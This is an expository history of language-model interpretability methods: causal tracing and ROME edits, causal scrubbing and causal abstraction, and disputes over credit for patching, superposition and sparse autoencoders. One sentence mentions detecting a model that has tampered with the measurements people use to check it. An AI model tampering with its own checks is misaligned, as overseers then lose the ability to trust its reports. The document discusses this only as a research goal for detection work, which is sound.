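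Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can best alter the output. Because layers add to a shared stream, an edit in one can override what several others contribute. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average. They acknowledge Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them.

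Meng and colleagues had partly anticipated this in the ROME paper, where they conjectured that any one of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. This would explain why an edit works at a layer where tracing finds little, although Hase and colleagues saw high scores well outside the middle layers too. But the conjecture also weakens the argument from editing. If a new fact can go into almost any layer, a successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was stored there.

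### Later tests of the link

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) made the same objection to editing in general. It started from a known method for making a language model more truthful. The method uses probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and adds a fixed vector to each one's output. This worked far better at the chosen heads than at random ones, which seemed to show that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

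Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits at random heads now often worked as well as edits at the chosen heads, and about as well as fine-tuning the full model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were enough on their own. None of the five had scored well with the probes. The original difference between chosen and random heads had apparently come from using a weak edit.

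ROME is open to the same doubt because it also finds its value vector by optimisation. If optimisation can make almost any site produce "Paris", its success at one site is little evidence of how the model produced "Seattle". However, Wang and Veitch studied one behaviour in one model, and their edits changed attention outputs rather than stored facts. ROME's edits also had to pass tests of generalisation and specificity, and edits at some sites did better on these tests than edits at others.

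Recent work on editing reflects both views of tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it to choose layers. In the three models tested, traces for a rule's formula and verbal description peak in earlier layers than traces for instances of the rule, so the method edits different groups of layers for each. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead chooses layers by trying edits directly. It covers two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest traces were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits remained effective beyond the layers where tracing effects were large. Both correlations compare groups of layers rather than individual facts, so the LLaDA result does not contradict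 Hase and colleagues.

Tracing may also be too unstable to assign a single fact to a single layer. With *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such methods, the trace peaked at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location, and at layers 18 and 14 for two wordings of the Space Needle's. These are only a few examples, but if they are typical, a trace depends on the wording as well as the fact, and its peak is a poor guide to where the model stores the fact.

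### What circuits researchers kept

Circuits researchers used the patching experiment much more than the edits. In the indirect object study, for example, Redwood's team found the responsible heads by patching activations and tested the circuit without changing any weights. Mediation could now serve as a common language for the two communities. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a framework for all interpretability research, and its co-authors include Bau and Belinkov as well as Samuel Marks of Anthropic.

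Earlier in the circuits lineage, Cammarata and colleagues had used weights to test an explanation more strictly, by building artificial curve detectors by hand. ROME is a weaker test because, although it specifies which matrix to change and how to identify the subject, it uses gradient descent to find the vector that produces the new answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand how such vectors represent what the model has learned.

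## Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction (2022–2025)

Redwood Research's indirect object study judged its circuit by three criteria, one of which required searching for the groups of heads most likely to expose a flaw. A month later, in December 2022, Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues on another Redwood team published *Causal Scrubbing*, which proposed a test that gives a whole explanation a single score. They complained that researchers usually improvised a new test for each explanation, so readers had to master the details of a result before they could judge it. They wanted something closer to the automatic checks that programmers run on software. They also hoped that computers could eventually search for explanations, including ones no person could understand, by optimising the score.

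### How the test works

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues define a hypothesis as an account of what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it to produce a behaviour. The researcher expresses the hypothesis with two graphs. One shows the model's computation, with a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds another. The other shows a simpler algorithm, and the researcher matches each of its nodes with a node of the model. Under the hypothesis, any unmatched part of the model is irrelevant to the behaviour.

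Redwood's teaching example is a network that receives three numbers and checks whether either of the first two exceeds 3. Its three components, A, B and C, feed a final node. The hypothesis is that A checks the first number, B checks the second, and the final node outputs yes if either check succeeds, while C and the third number do not affect the output.

If this is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless. The researcher can swap A's activation for its activation on any other input that gives the same result on A's check. She can also take anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as C's output, from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements together, working backwards from the output (the numbers here are invented):

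1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 1, 9). The correct answer is yes, because 5 exceeds 3.
2. For A, draw another input whose first number exceeds 3, say (8, 2, 4). For B, draw one whose second number does not, say (7, 0, 6). For C, draw any input.
3. Do the same for whatever feeds A and B. A keeps the 8 but takes its other two numbers from a random input, so it might receive (8, 6, 3). B keeps the 0 and might receive (4, 0, 1).
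4. Let the final node compute its answer from these activations, and compare it with the correct answer for the reference input.

Nothing from the reference input is left, but the network should still output yes. Suppose A actually responds only when both the first and third numbers exceed 3. It would then respond to (5, 1, 9) but not to (8, 6, 3), and the network would wrongly output no. Over many random draws, errors like this lower the score.

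In a real model, one component feeds many others, and its output may matter to only some of them. Causal scrubbing therefore treats the model as a tree, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of each component along it, so that each copy can run on a different input. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, so detailed hypotheses can take a long time to test.

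The score compares the model's loss after scrubbing with two reference points:

performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − loss of the intact model)

Shuffling the labels pairs each of the model's outputs with the correct answer to some other input. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix* explains that this corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. The resulting loss is higher than that of a cautious guess, because a confident model makes confident mistakes when its outputs are paired with the wrong labels. A score can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and the appendix warns against reading it as a true fraction.

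### The case for resampling

Olsson and colleagues had ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero, and the indirect object study had replaced outputs with averages. Redwood's team gave three reasons for preferring resampling ablation, which takes the replacement from a real input.

One problem with replacing a component's activation with zero or its mean is that the component may never produce that value. If its activations lie around a ring, for instance, their mean falls in the empty middle, and training has not determined how the rest of the model responds to it.

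This can distort the results in either direction. Suppose a model predicts a quantity and gives larger answers when a certain module is set to its mean. Mean ablation will then make the module look useful on examples where the model already guesses too high, and will appear to improve the model where it guesses too low, even though the module may be irrelevant in both cases.

The third objection is that a fixed value removes variation the model may depend on. The team imagines a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but it has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero triggers the fallback and makes M2 look unimportant. If M2's output is instead replaced with its output on another input, the model still relies on M2, so it performs worse. Redwood's example is artificial, but the backup heads in GPT-2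 show that the concern is realistic.

Resampling a component is a harsher test than setting it to zero, because resampling can introduce misleading information as well as remove useful information. A model that makes confident predictions may then do worse than random guessing.

### Results on brackets

Redwood's team first applied the method to a small transformer with three layers of two heads each. The model classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced, such as "(())", or unbalanced. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed it combines two tests. Two heads check that the string begins with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind. A third head checks that, reading from the right, opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. The string "())(" has equal numbers but fails the third head's test because its last bracket is an opening one.

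This division of labour recovered 93% of performance. The team then added claims about how the heads get their information. One was that the first two heads rely on the proportion of opening brackets, which a single head in the first layer computes. The other was that the third head collects a separate pass or fail from every position in the string. Redwood Research reports these scores:

| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
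|---|---|
| Division of labour, plus the source of the first two heads' information | 88% |
| Division of labour, plus the source of the third head's information | 84% |
| All three claims | 72% |

More specific hypotheses usually score lower because they permit more replacements. Testing the full hypothesis mixes activations from up to 51 different inputs to produce a single answer.

The researchers' earlier description left out the check on the opening bracket and scored 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%. They pointed out that they could not have known from the 88% score that the description was wrong. Strings that pass the incomplete test usually pass the full one too, so few replacements exposed the difference.

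The 72% score is also less impressive than it looks. The intact model had a loss of 0.0003, the shuffled baseline 4.30 and the scrubbed model 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that gives every string a 26% probability of being balanced has a loss of 0.573, less than half that of the scrubbed model. With this program as the baseline, the score would be about −113%. The researchers acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. They still considered the result meaningful, because the model's predictions are so confident that each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and they expected that recalibrating its outputs would be enough to beat the constant prediction.

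### Results on induction heads

The second test examined induction heads in a two-layer model without feed-forward networks. In *Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads*, the researchers warned that they would not reach a fully specific or fully understandable hypothesis. Their first hypothesis was close to Anthropic's account, in which the first layer affects the induction head only through the head's keys.

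The team tested this on web text, at tokens after which repeating an earlier pattern often helps prediction. It measured the loss on the actual next token, whether or not that token continued the pattern, because it also wanted to explain what determines when the model uses induction. The simple hypothesis recovered only 35% of performance.

Three changes raised this to 86%. The researchers let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one. They allowed its queries and values to include what the first layer adds at the current position. They also treated separately three first-layer heads that attend to repeated occurrences of the current token, assuming that what matters is the output these heads would have if each position attended only to itself.

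This is good evidence that the simple account leaves out much of what the heads do in ordinary text. The 86% is harder to interpret because part of the gain comes from exempting more information from replacement, which tends to improve a score whether or not anyone understands how the model uses that information.

Variengien, a co-author of the indirect object study, later used causal scrubbing to test that study's circuit in GPT-2. In his first experiment, he left the feed-forward networks unscrubbed and, among the attention heads, protected only those in the circuit, treating their queries, keys, values and positions separately. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of *Causal Scrubbing*, called the results on this circuit mediocre.

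### How false explanations can score well

A low score shows that an explanation is missing something, but an incorrect explanation can still score high. The appendix gives an example in which scrubbing makes a model look much better than it is. The model receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. Half the rounds are easy and half are hard. A correct guess earns 2 points in an easy round and 10 in a hard one, a wrong guess loses 1 point in an easy round and 20 in a hard one, and "I don't know" scores zero. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points per round.

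Under the false hypothesis that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds, scrubbing may replace a hard round whose answer is 1 with any input for which the hypothesis predicts the output 1. Half of these inputs are other hard rounds, where the model declines, and half are easy rounds in which the model guessed 1. In hard rounds, the scrubbed model therefore earns 10 points half the time and never guesses wrongly. Its average rises to about 2.6 points, roughly ten times the real figure, because the hypothesis uses the correct answers to determine which inputs can be substituted.

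Similar problems can arise by accident. Some heads, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2, counteract a rule that does not always apply. If a researcher studies only examples where the rule applies, a hypothesis that omits these heads can make the rest of the circuit look more complete than it is. Resampling parts of an input independently can also average out harmful noise. When the team split the third head's input in the bracket model into several parts and resampled them separately, the score rose from 77% to 84%, although the hypothesis had become more specific. The team concluded that the increase was unjustified.

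Average loss can also hide errors. A commenter on the appendix imagined a network that computes the sine of its input, tested on examples whose correct answer is always zero. If scrubbing under some explanation made the network output the cosine instead, the average squared error would be the same, and the explanation would score 100% despite describing a different function. The commenter suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original ones directly. One author replied that researchers would then have to explain every bit of noise in the model's behaviour, and that matching outputs can still hide parts that cancel out. For example, a network that computes sine plus sine minus sine matches an explanation with a single sine. A discussion of *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* raised the same objection to loss, and noted that on some tasks the structure of the data prevents resampling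 from distinguishing rival hypotheses.

In response, Redwood's team proposed an adversarial check, which it credited mostly to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. An opponent may add details to the hypothesis, and if these change the score considerably, the hypothesis left out something important. In the hash example, an opponent could require that hard rounds be replaced only with other hard rounds. The idea remained unfinished because the team did not know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model's computation in incompatible ways.

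Even scores obtained honestly were hard to interpret. A few months after publication, a co-author wrote in the comments that the induction and bracket explanations got "numbers like 20% and 50%", and admitted not knowing what such numbers meant. The published scores for the final hypotheses were 86% and 72%, and the comment does not explain the difference. It may refer loosely to other versions of the experiments. Using a constant guess as the baseline would not explain the difference, because the bracket score would then be negative.

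### Redwood's sources and the Stanford method

Chan and colleagues said their work was strongly inspired by that of Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien on indirect object identification. They also thanked Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC for ideas about heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion about a network without proving it and can be overturned by further arguments. They cited causal tracing only as an example of improvised testing, and they described Meng's edits as replacing activations, although the edits changed weights.

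The post did not cite the Stanford group, which had been using interchange interventions since 2020 to test whether networks implement particular algorithms. According to Stanford AI Lab, Li, Nye and Andreas also used the method in 2021 to look for implicit representations of meaning in language models.

A reader raised the similarity to causal abstraction in the comments on Redwood's post. One reply described causal scrubbing as "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. Another commenter, who was working on a third approach, disagreed, calling the differences matters of implementation. In the Stanford papers, the algorithm proposed as an explanation had to produce the same type of output as the network. The Stanford group measured partial success by the largest set of examples on which an explanation held perfectly, and it made one swap at a time. It also allowed swaps that should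 change the answer, which causal scrubbing does not.

Another comment noted that a January 2023 paper by Geiger's group had removed all but the last of these differences. The commenter who had listed them thought that the measures of success still differed, and now considered Redwood's use of a tree more significant. The Redwood team later explained that it had known of Geiger's work well before writing the post, thought its own method importantly different, and had forgotten to cite the earlier papers. This rules out strictly independent discovery, but leaves open whether the Stanford method influenced Redwood's design.

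### Explanations on which the tests disagree

The commenter and several co-authors later published a detailed comparison of causal scrubbing and causal abstraction. Both methods use a simple graph, a map from that graph to the network, and activations from other inputs, and both usually check only the final output. But one method can accept an explanation that the other rejects.

Suppose a network adds two numbers, storing the first in component A and the second in component B. A false explanation might be that each component stores both numbers and the network adds the pair in A. Causal scrubbing can replace A's activation only with one from an input with the same pair of numbers, which is the same input. The replacement therefore changes nothing, and the explanation gets a perfect score. An interchange intervention can patch A's activation from the input (4, 5) into a run on (1, 2). If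 the explanation were true, the output would be 4 + 5 = 9, but the network outputs 4 + 2 = 6, so the explanation fails.

The comparison also includes an example that causal scrubbing handles correctly but the early Stanford method does not. A network has five identical components that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority answer. A false explanation is that two components check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both, with the network outputting yes if at least four checks succeed. If the researcher swaps one component at a time, this explanation predicts the network's output every time.

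Causal scrubbing swaps all five together. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18 and the reference input is 7. A component that supposedly checks for "at least 5" can then take its activation from 18, for which it actually outputs no. The network outputs yes in only 11 of 16 cases, when it should do so in all 16. Interchange interventions can also detect the error if the researcher swaps several components at once, as later versions allow.

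A third approach, locally consistent abstraction, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables and checks each step separately. It disagrees with the other two in both directions:

| Faulty explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Locally consistent abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component stores the whole input | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
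| Includes an invented mechanism that does not affect the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Describes only one of two identical circuits whose outputs the network averages | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |

The tree makes causal scrubbing stricter in another way. Suppose A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed the output. In the original graph, patching B and C cuts the output off from A, so at most two inputs can affect the output. The tree has three separate paths from A to the output, and each can start from a different input. Causal scrubbing can therefore produce combinations of activations that interchange interventions on the original graph cannot, and it may reject an explanation that passes tests using only those interventions.

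Whether a stricter test is better depends on what the researcher wants to explain. When a commenter asked Redwood's team why it did not also make swaps that should change the model's behaviour, the team replied that such swaps might push the model into states it never normally reaches, where a correct explanation of its normal behaviour could fail. The Stanford method carries that risk, but it can expose an explanation that overstates the role of every component.

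### The general theory of causal abstraction

The January 2023 paper mentioned in the comments was the first version of *Causal Abstraction*, which the Journal of Machine Learning Research published in May 2025. In it, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extend the 2021 theory and argue that it can serve as a common language for activation patching, path patching, causal mediation, causal tracing, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and several other methods.

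The older theory assigned each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons. This doesn't work if a network stores a variable along a direction that many neurons share. Suppose two neurons store one variable as their sum and another as their difference. On an input where they hold (3, 1), the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. To change the sum to 10 without changing the difference, the researcher must set the neurons to (6, 4). On an input where they hold (1, 5), the same change requires (3, 7). No fixed pair of values works for every input, because the new values depend on the original ones.

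Geiger and colleagues therefore define a more general operation, the interventional, which takes the rule that computes a neuron's value and returns a new rule. They also prove under what conditions a family of these operations behaves like ordinary interventions on a different set of variables. In the example, the researcher can describe the network by the sum and difference of the two neurons' values instead of the values themselves, and then set the sum to 10. Distributed alignment search, a method from the same group, finds suitable directions by training a rotation of the activations until swaps along them have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

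Redwood's researchers had handled directions more informally. They allowed any rewriting of the model that left its outputs unchanged, so they could split a component's output into the part along one direction and the rest, and scrub each separately. In the bracket model, they wrote one head's output as the value they predicted plus an error, and tested whether the error mattered.

The theory fits some of the methods on its list better than others. Causal mediation fits well because the Stanford group models it as a chain from input to mediator to output, which is exact whenever the mediator carries the input's entire effect. Single heads and neurons usually carry only part of the effect, so most real studies need the theory's approximate version. Path patching also translates directly into a sequence of interchange interventions, in which the result of one supplies the activations for the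 next.

Geiger and colleagues use a simple model of ablation with an input, an output and a switch that records whether the researcher has ablated the component. The output depends on both the input and the switch. The model is accurate but has no variable for what the component represents. They acknowledge that an ablation study can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

They treat causal scrubbing the same way, although they say it does not fit their general scheme for circuits, partly because it replaces activations inside the circuit as well as outside it. Their model again has an input, an output and a switch, which now indicates whether scrubbing has taken place. In the example of numbers above 3, the hypothesis about A and B only determines which replacements count as scrubbing and is not part of the model itself.

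Causal abstraction therefore covers causal scrubbing in a weak sense. A model with a switch could describe almost any experiment with a treated and an untreated condition, and describing scrubbing this way does not make a scrubbing score evidence that the network implements the researcher's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues also equate Redwood's measure with the share of cases in which the scrubbed network gives the expected output. This is right if performance means accuracy, but not for the average loss that Redwood used, as the sine and cosine example shows.

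They also acknowledge the limits of other methods. A sparse autoencoder would translate a network's activations exactly only if it reconstructed them perfectly, which never happens in practice. Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations can show how to control the model without showing how it reasons. The theory may be most useful in practice for making such differences explicit, since methods described in the same terms can support very different conclusions.

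### Redwood gives up on interpretability

Redwood's team stopped working on interpretability a few months after *Causal Scrubbing* appeared. In a later review in the original post's comments, Shlegeris called causal scrubbing a solid intellectual contribution and said it had mainly produced negative results about interpretability. These results helped persuade the team to leave the field, which he was glad about. He also wished the team had never tried to produce faithful explanations at all.

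He still thought the elaborate procedure was necessary, because he saw no way to score a whole explanation with one number except by applying every replacement at once. But few researchers had adopted it. He suspected that this was because the method is tedious to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers care little about checking whether their explanations are faithful. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model. He recommended judging work on model internals by how useful it is for practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check it.

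A co-author largely agreed but pointed out that people had used the method, mostly on very small models. The co-author had tested published explanations of a network that does modular arithmetic and found that they held up well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of public interpretability challenges, and Erik Jenner was pursuing closely related research.

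Shlegeris's pessimism about larger models has some support from people who remained in the field. In the discussion of *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), Rohin Shah defended the search for small circuits but conceded that, even for a single behaviour, researchers do not find meaningfully small circuits that recover 99% of the loss.

The low scores are a weaker reason to give up on faithful explanations. They show that the simple accounts of induction heads and the bracket model were incomplete. But the author who admitted not knowing what the scores meant thought it plausible that such explanations were already good enough for making AI systems safe, and equally plausible that they were nearly useless.

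## Disputes over priority and credit (2022–2026)

Redwood's team said it had forgotten to cite the Stanford papers on interchange interventions. Some researchers thought such lapses had become a pattern. From 2023 they complained publicly that AI safety researchers, including those in the circuits community, kept rediscovering older results and giving them new names.

### The complaints

Stephen Casper of MIT made the most detailed case. He had already co-written *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, most of them on the internals of neural networks. The survey calls the state of interpretability research largely unproductive and notes that many successes of circuit analysis had involved toy models and intensive work by human experts, but it does not accuse anyone of reinvention. By Casper's count, only one of the survey's 21 subsections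 on methods was about circuits, and AI safety researchers had done a significant part of the work in only four.

Casper, who posts online as scasper, made the charge explicit in 2023 in a post on blind spots in AI safety interpretability research. He wrote that he had often heard people in this community advise newcomers to start projects rather than read the literature. He then listed ideas that he thought it had reinvented, reframed or renamed:

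- Working out which algorithm a network runs is much like program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification. That field is mature enough to have textbooks on why the problem is hard.
- Polysemantic neurons and superposition are largely what other researchers had studied as "entanglement".
- Using gradients or ablations to find parts of a network that causal scrubbing can remove is a form of network compression. A compressed network may perform a task without showing how the full network does it.
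- A 2022 method by Burns and colleagues, which looks for signs in a model's activations that it is about to say something false, is a kind of probe, but its authors did not engage with the probing literature.

The last item lies outside the circuits lineage. Some of the complaints from NLP researchers that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected, mostly from social media, also concern work outside it. Yonatan Belinkov's is the best documented. In 2023 he welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on interpreting and controlling language models through their representations, but regretted that they had ignored about five years of work on the same topics. The paper introduced "representation engineering", which they presented as an alternative to studying neurons and circuits, so its omissions are weak evidence about the habits of circuits researchers.

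Others complained more broadly or without naming a target. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when "we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon blamed a large group of language model researchers who did not read the ACL literature. Yoav Artzi thought an ability under discussion was probably not new and pointed to a 2014 paper by Levy and Goldberg.

Two complaints concern work closer to the circuits lineage. Shauli Ravfogel, a co-author of *Amnesic Probing*, wrote in 2023 that a post did not acknowledge that many of its claims, apart from its use of an autoencoder, had appeared before. He did not name the post, but his description fits the work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 Tim Davidson wrote that the mechanistic interpretability community was rediscovering the complicated shapes that representations can form, and recommended earlier work that would let its members skip some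 steps.

Remarks like these show that the frustration was fairly widespread, but they are too short to establish who had which idea first. Three cases allow a closer comparison.

### Activation patching

In 2020, Vig's team and the Stanford group both used activation patching, replacing activations with values from other inputs. The ROME paper, which used patching to trace facts, appeared in February 2022. Later that year, Neel Nanda published a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability that attributed the technique to ROME. Saphra and Wiegreffe correct this in a footnote and credit the two earlier groups with first applying it to neural networks.

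The 2020 papers had already used the basic experiment to measure how much a component matters or to test what it represents, but they did not search through every token and layer, as ROME later did.

Meng and colleagues and Redwood's team both acknowledged Vig's work, so this was not reinvention. Vig's work lost credit later, as people learned the method from ROME and from guides based on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials often begin their history of language model interpretability in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who rely on them may never hear of the 2020 papers.

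*CSP-Atlas* (2026), a study of circuits in a transformer for Python code, still cites only the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues for "activation patching and causal tracing". They deserve credit for causal tracing but not for patching in general.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In 2020, *Zoom In* called neurons that respond to several unrelated things "polysemantic" and suggested superposition as an explanation. Casper traces the problem back to 2012, when Bengio and colleagues wrote about the "entanglement" of representations across neurons. A large literature on disentangling them followed. According to Casper, *Zoom In* mentions this literature once, without a citation. He believes that Olah's team knew of it, so independent discovery is a weak defence here.

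The two ideas overlap but are not the same. Räuker and colleagues describe the aim of disentanglement as a closer match between individual neurons and interpretable concepts, and treat entanglement as a generalisation of polysemanticity to whole layers. Suppose a layer stores two features, a and b, in two neurons:

neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

Both neurons are polysemantic, but the layer has enough dimensions for both features. Half the sum of the neurons' activations gives a, and half their difference gives b, so a change of axes separates the features.

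Now suppose the layer has to store three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, in the same two neurons. It can assign each feature a direction in the plane, 120° from the other two. Reading the layer along the first direction gives

x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

and the other two readings follow the same pattern. If only x₁ is active, with a value of 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative readings to zero, as many networks do, recovers the features perfectly. If x₁ and x₂ are both active, the first two readings fall to ½ and the layer understates both.

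In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. This works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. With three features and two neurons, no change of axes can give each feature its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, studied the effect in small networks. Casper is right that the older literature had identified the symptom, but the circuits researchers proposed a more specific cause, which calls for a different remedy.

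A closer precedent for that explanation comes from NLP. In a paper first posted in 2016 and published in 2018, Arora and colleagues studied word vectors, which give each word a single list of numbers whatever its meaning in a particular sentence. They argued that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses:

vector for "tie" ≈ α₁ × (clothing) + α₂ × (drawn match) + α₃ × (fastening)

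Arora and colleagues described a word's senses as lying in "superposition" and recovered them with sparse coding, which writes each vector as a sum of a few directions from a shared list. The list had about 2,000 directions, far more than the vectors had dimensions. The group therefore had the term, the linear description and a method for recovering the senses well before *Zoom In*, but they had no account of the neurons inside a network or of how a network can compute with features that interfere with one another.

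The circuits researchers gave a different history. *Toy Models of Superposition* traces the idea to two separate origins, the attempt to explain polysemantic neurons and work by Cheung and colleagues on whether a single set of weights can hold several independent models. It does not list Arora's paper as an origin, although Casper considers the discussion of earlier research in *Toy Models* much more thorough than that in *Zoom In*.

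Later papers divide the credit differently. *SAFR* (2025), which proposes a way to train more interpretable networks, calls Arora's paper and a 2016 work by Gabriel Goh foundational and says that Olah's team developed the idea from there. Goh was himself part of the circuits team and later co-wrote *Zoom In*. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) mistakenly credits the term "polysemanticity" to *Toy Models*, which circuits researchers published two years after *Zoom In*.

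Casper's criticism is stronger for a related method, softmax linear units, which Elhage and colleagues used to train language models in 2022. These units make the neurons in a layer compete to be active, which encourages each to specialise. Machine learning researchers had long used such competition, called lateral inhibition. AlexNet, the 2012 image model that helped start the deep learning boom, included a form of it, and Räuker and colleagues list several papers that used it to separate features. Casper complains that Elhage and colleagues discussed very little of this work and made their technique look more original than it was.

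### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores more features than it has neurons, a researcher needs some way to recover them. In 2023 two papers from the circuits lineage made sparse autoencoders the most popular one. Cunningham and colleagues applied them to the residual stream, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic to the neurons of a feed-forward network. For an activation vector x, a typical sparse autoencoder computes

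f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector f says how strongly each feature is active, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Training adjusts W, D and the constants b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive.

Sparse coding minimises almost the same quantity as a sparse autoencoder. Both look for a matrix D and a sparse f such that Df is close to x, but sparse coding solves for f separately for each vector x, whereas an autoencoder learns one formula that computes f for every vector. NLP researchers had already used both methods. The table compares the 2023 papers with four earlier ones, by Faruqui et al., Arora et al., Subramanian et al. and Yun et al.

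| First author | Year | Vectors decomposed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui | 2015 | Word vectors | Sparse coding |
| Arora | 2016, published 2018 | Word vectors | Sparse coding |
| Subramanian | 2018 | Word vectors | Sparse autoencoder |
| Yun | 2021 | Hidden states of a transformer | Sparse coding |
| Cunningham | 2023 | Residual stream of a transformer | Sparse autoencoder |
| Bricken | 2023 | Feed-forward neurons of a transformer | Sparse autoencoder |

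Yun's paper is the most important precedent. The first three papers dealt with word vectors, which are the same in every sentence and so much simpler than a model's activations. Yun and colleagues decomposed vectors that change with the context, at different layers of BERT, two years before sparse autoencoders became popular. They also described these vectors as superpositions of learned factors. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a study of Othello-GPT, cites Yun but groups the paper with work on word embeddings, which makes it seem less related to the 2023 papers than it was. Cunningham and colleagues had cited Yun as one of the few earlier attempts to learn such features from a trained model.

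Saphra and Wiegreffe call sparse encoding a longstanding interest of NLP researchers. They are right, but some of the papers they list are weak precedents because they don't break activations into a dictionary of features. One is about whether sparse attention is easier to interpret, another is about sparse structured prediction, and a third is about learning which parts of a model to intervene on.

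The mathematical idea was therefore old by 2023, and so was its use in NLP. The circuits researchers' main contribution was to treat the features as parts of a circuit. The Othello-GPT study, for instance, used learned features to trace circuits without patching. Circuits researchers also applied the method on a much larger scale. In 2024 Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released autoencoders for every layer of one of Meta's Llama models. Ravfogel suspected that many of the findings in the post he criticised did not need an autoencoder. How well sparse autoencoders perform against simpler methods is a separate question, which researchers later tested directly.

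### The defence

Defenders of the circuits researchers point first to the researchers' aims. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Nanda said the core goal was to look at a finished network and "be really good at understanding what it does and why", even if understanding a single model took a long time. An NLP researcher who trains a probe for grammatical number has a narrower aim, and need not explain how the model computes or uses that information.

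Saphra and Wiegreffe accept only part of this. They think the goals and methods of circuits research on language directly continued existing work, though they count the discovery of induction heads as an advance.

Researchers also acknowledged earlier work in print more than the harshest complaints suggest, though they cited it unevenly. Elhage and colleagues, for example, discussed earlier studies of attention at length but left causal mediation out of their related work section.

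Others replied to Casper that a fresh start can be valuable in itself. One defended reframing and reinvention outright. Another thought that small-scale mechanisms might prove useful in unpredictable ways, since toy problems have often led to theories that solved real ones. The same reader thought it was far too strong to call circuit analysis a reinvention of program synthesis. A third said that different groups often use different terms for the same thing, which is normal in science, and that academics always complain that others don't cite their favourite work.

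In his replies, scasper agreed that reframing can be productive but denied that it had been in these cases. He objected to *Zoom In* and an earlier article by Olah's team both because they had left out citations and because he thought they had started a line of research that was causing confusion and redundant work. He had himself felt "confused and limited by the difference in terminology", and he believed the disentanglement literature had produced useful methods for building interpretable models while the safety community had not. He asked his critics to make a specific case for keeping the two literatures apart, rather than a general case for fresh thinking.

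Superposition is a partial answer. Olah's team started from puzzling neurons in an image model rather than from the goal of disentanglement, which led it to ask whether a network could have more features than neurons. But the example also shows a drawback of working apart, since Arora and colleagues had already recovered superposed word senses with sparse coding, and sparse autoencoders became popular in the circuits lineage only in 2023.

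Some of the neglect was deliberate. In another forum discussion, a defender of mechanistic work admitted to having rarely found academic interpretability interesting or useful, though they praised some academic papers. They also admitted that they had not read very widely, which makes their opinion a weak basis for ignoring a literature.

Nanda has since changed his mind about probing, one of the oldest NLP methods. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

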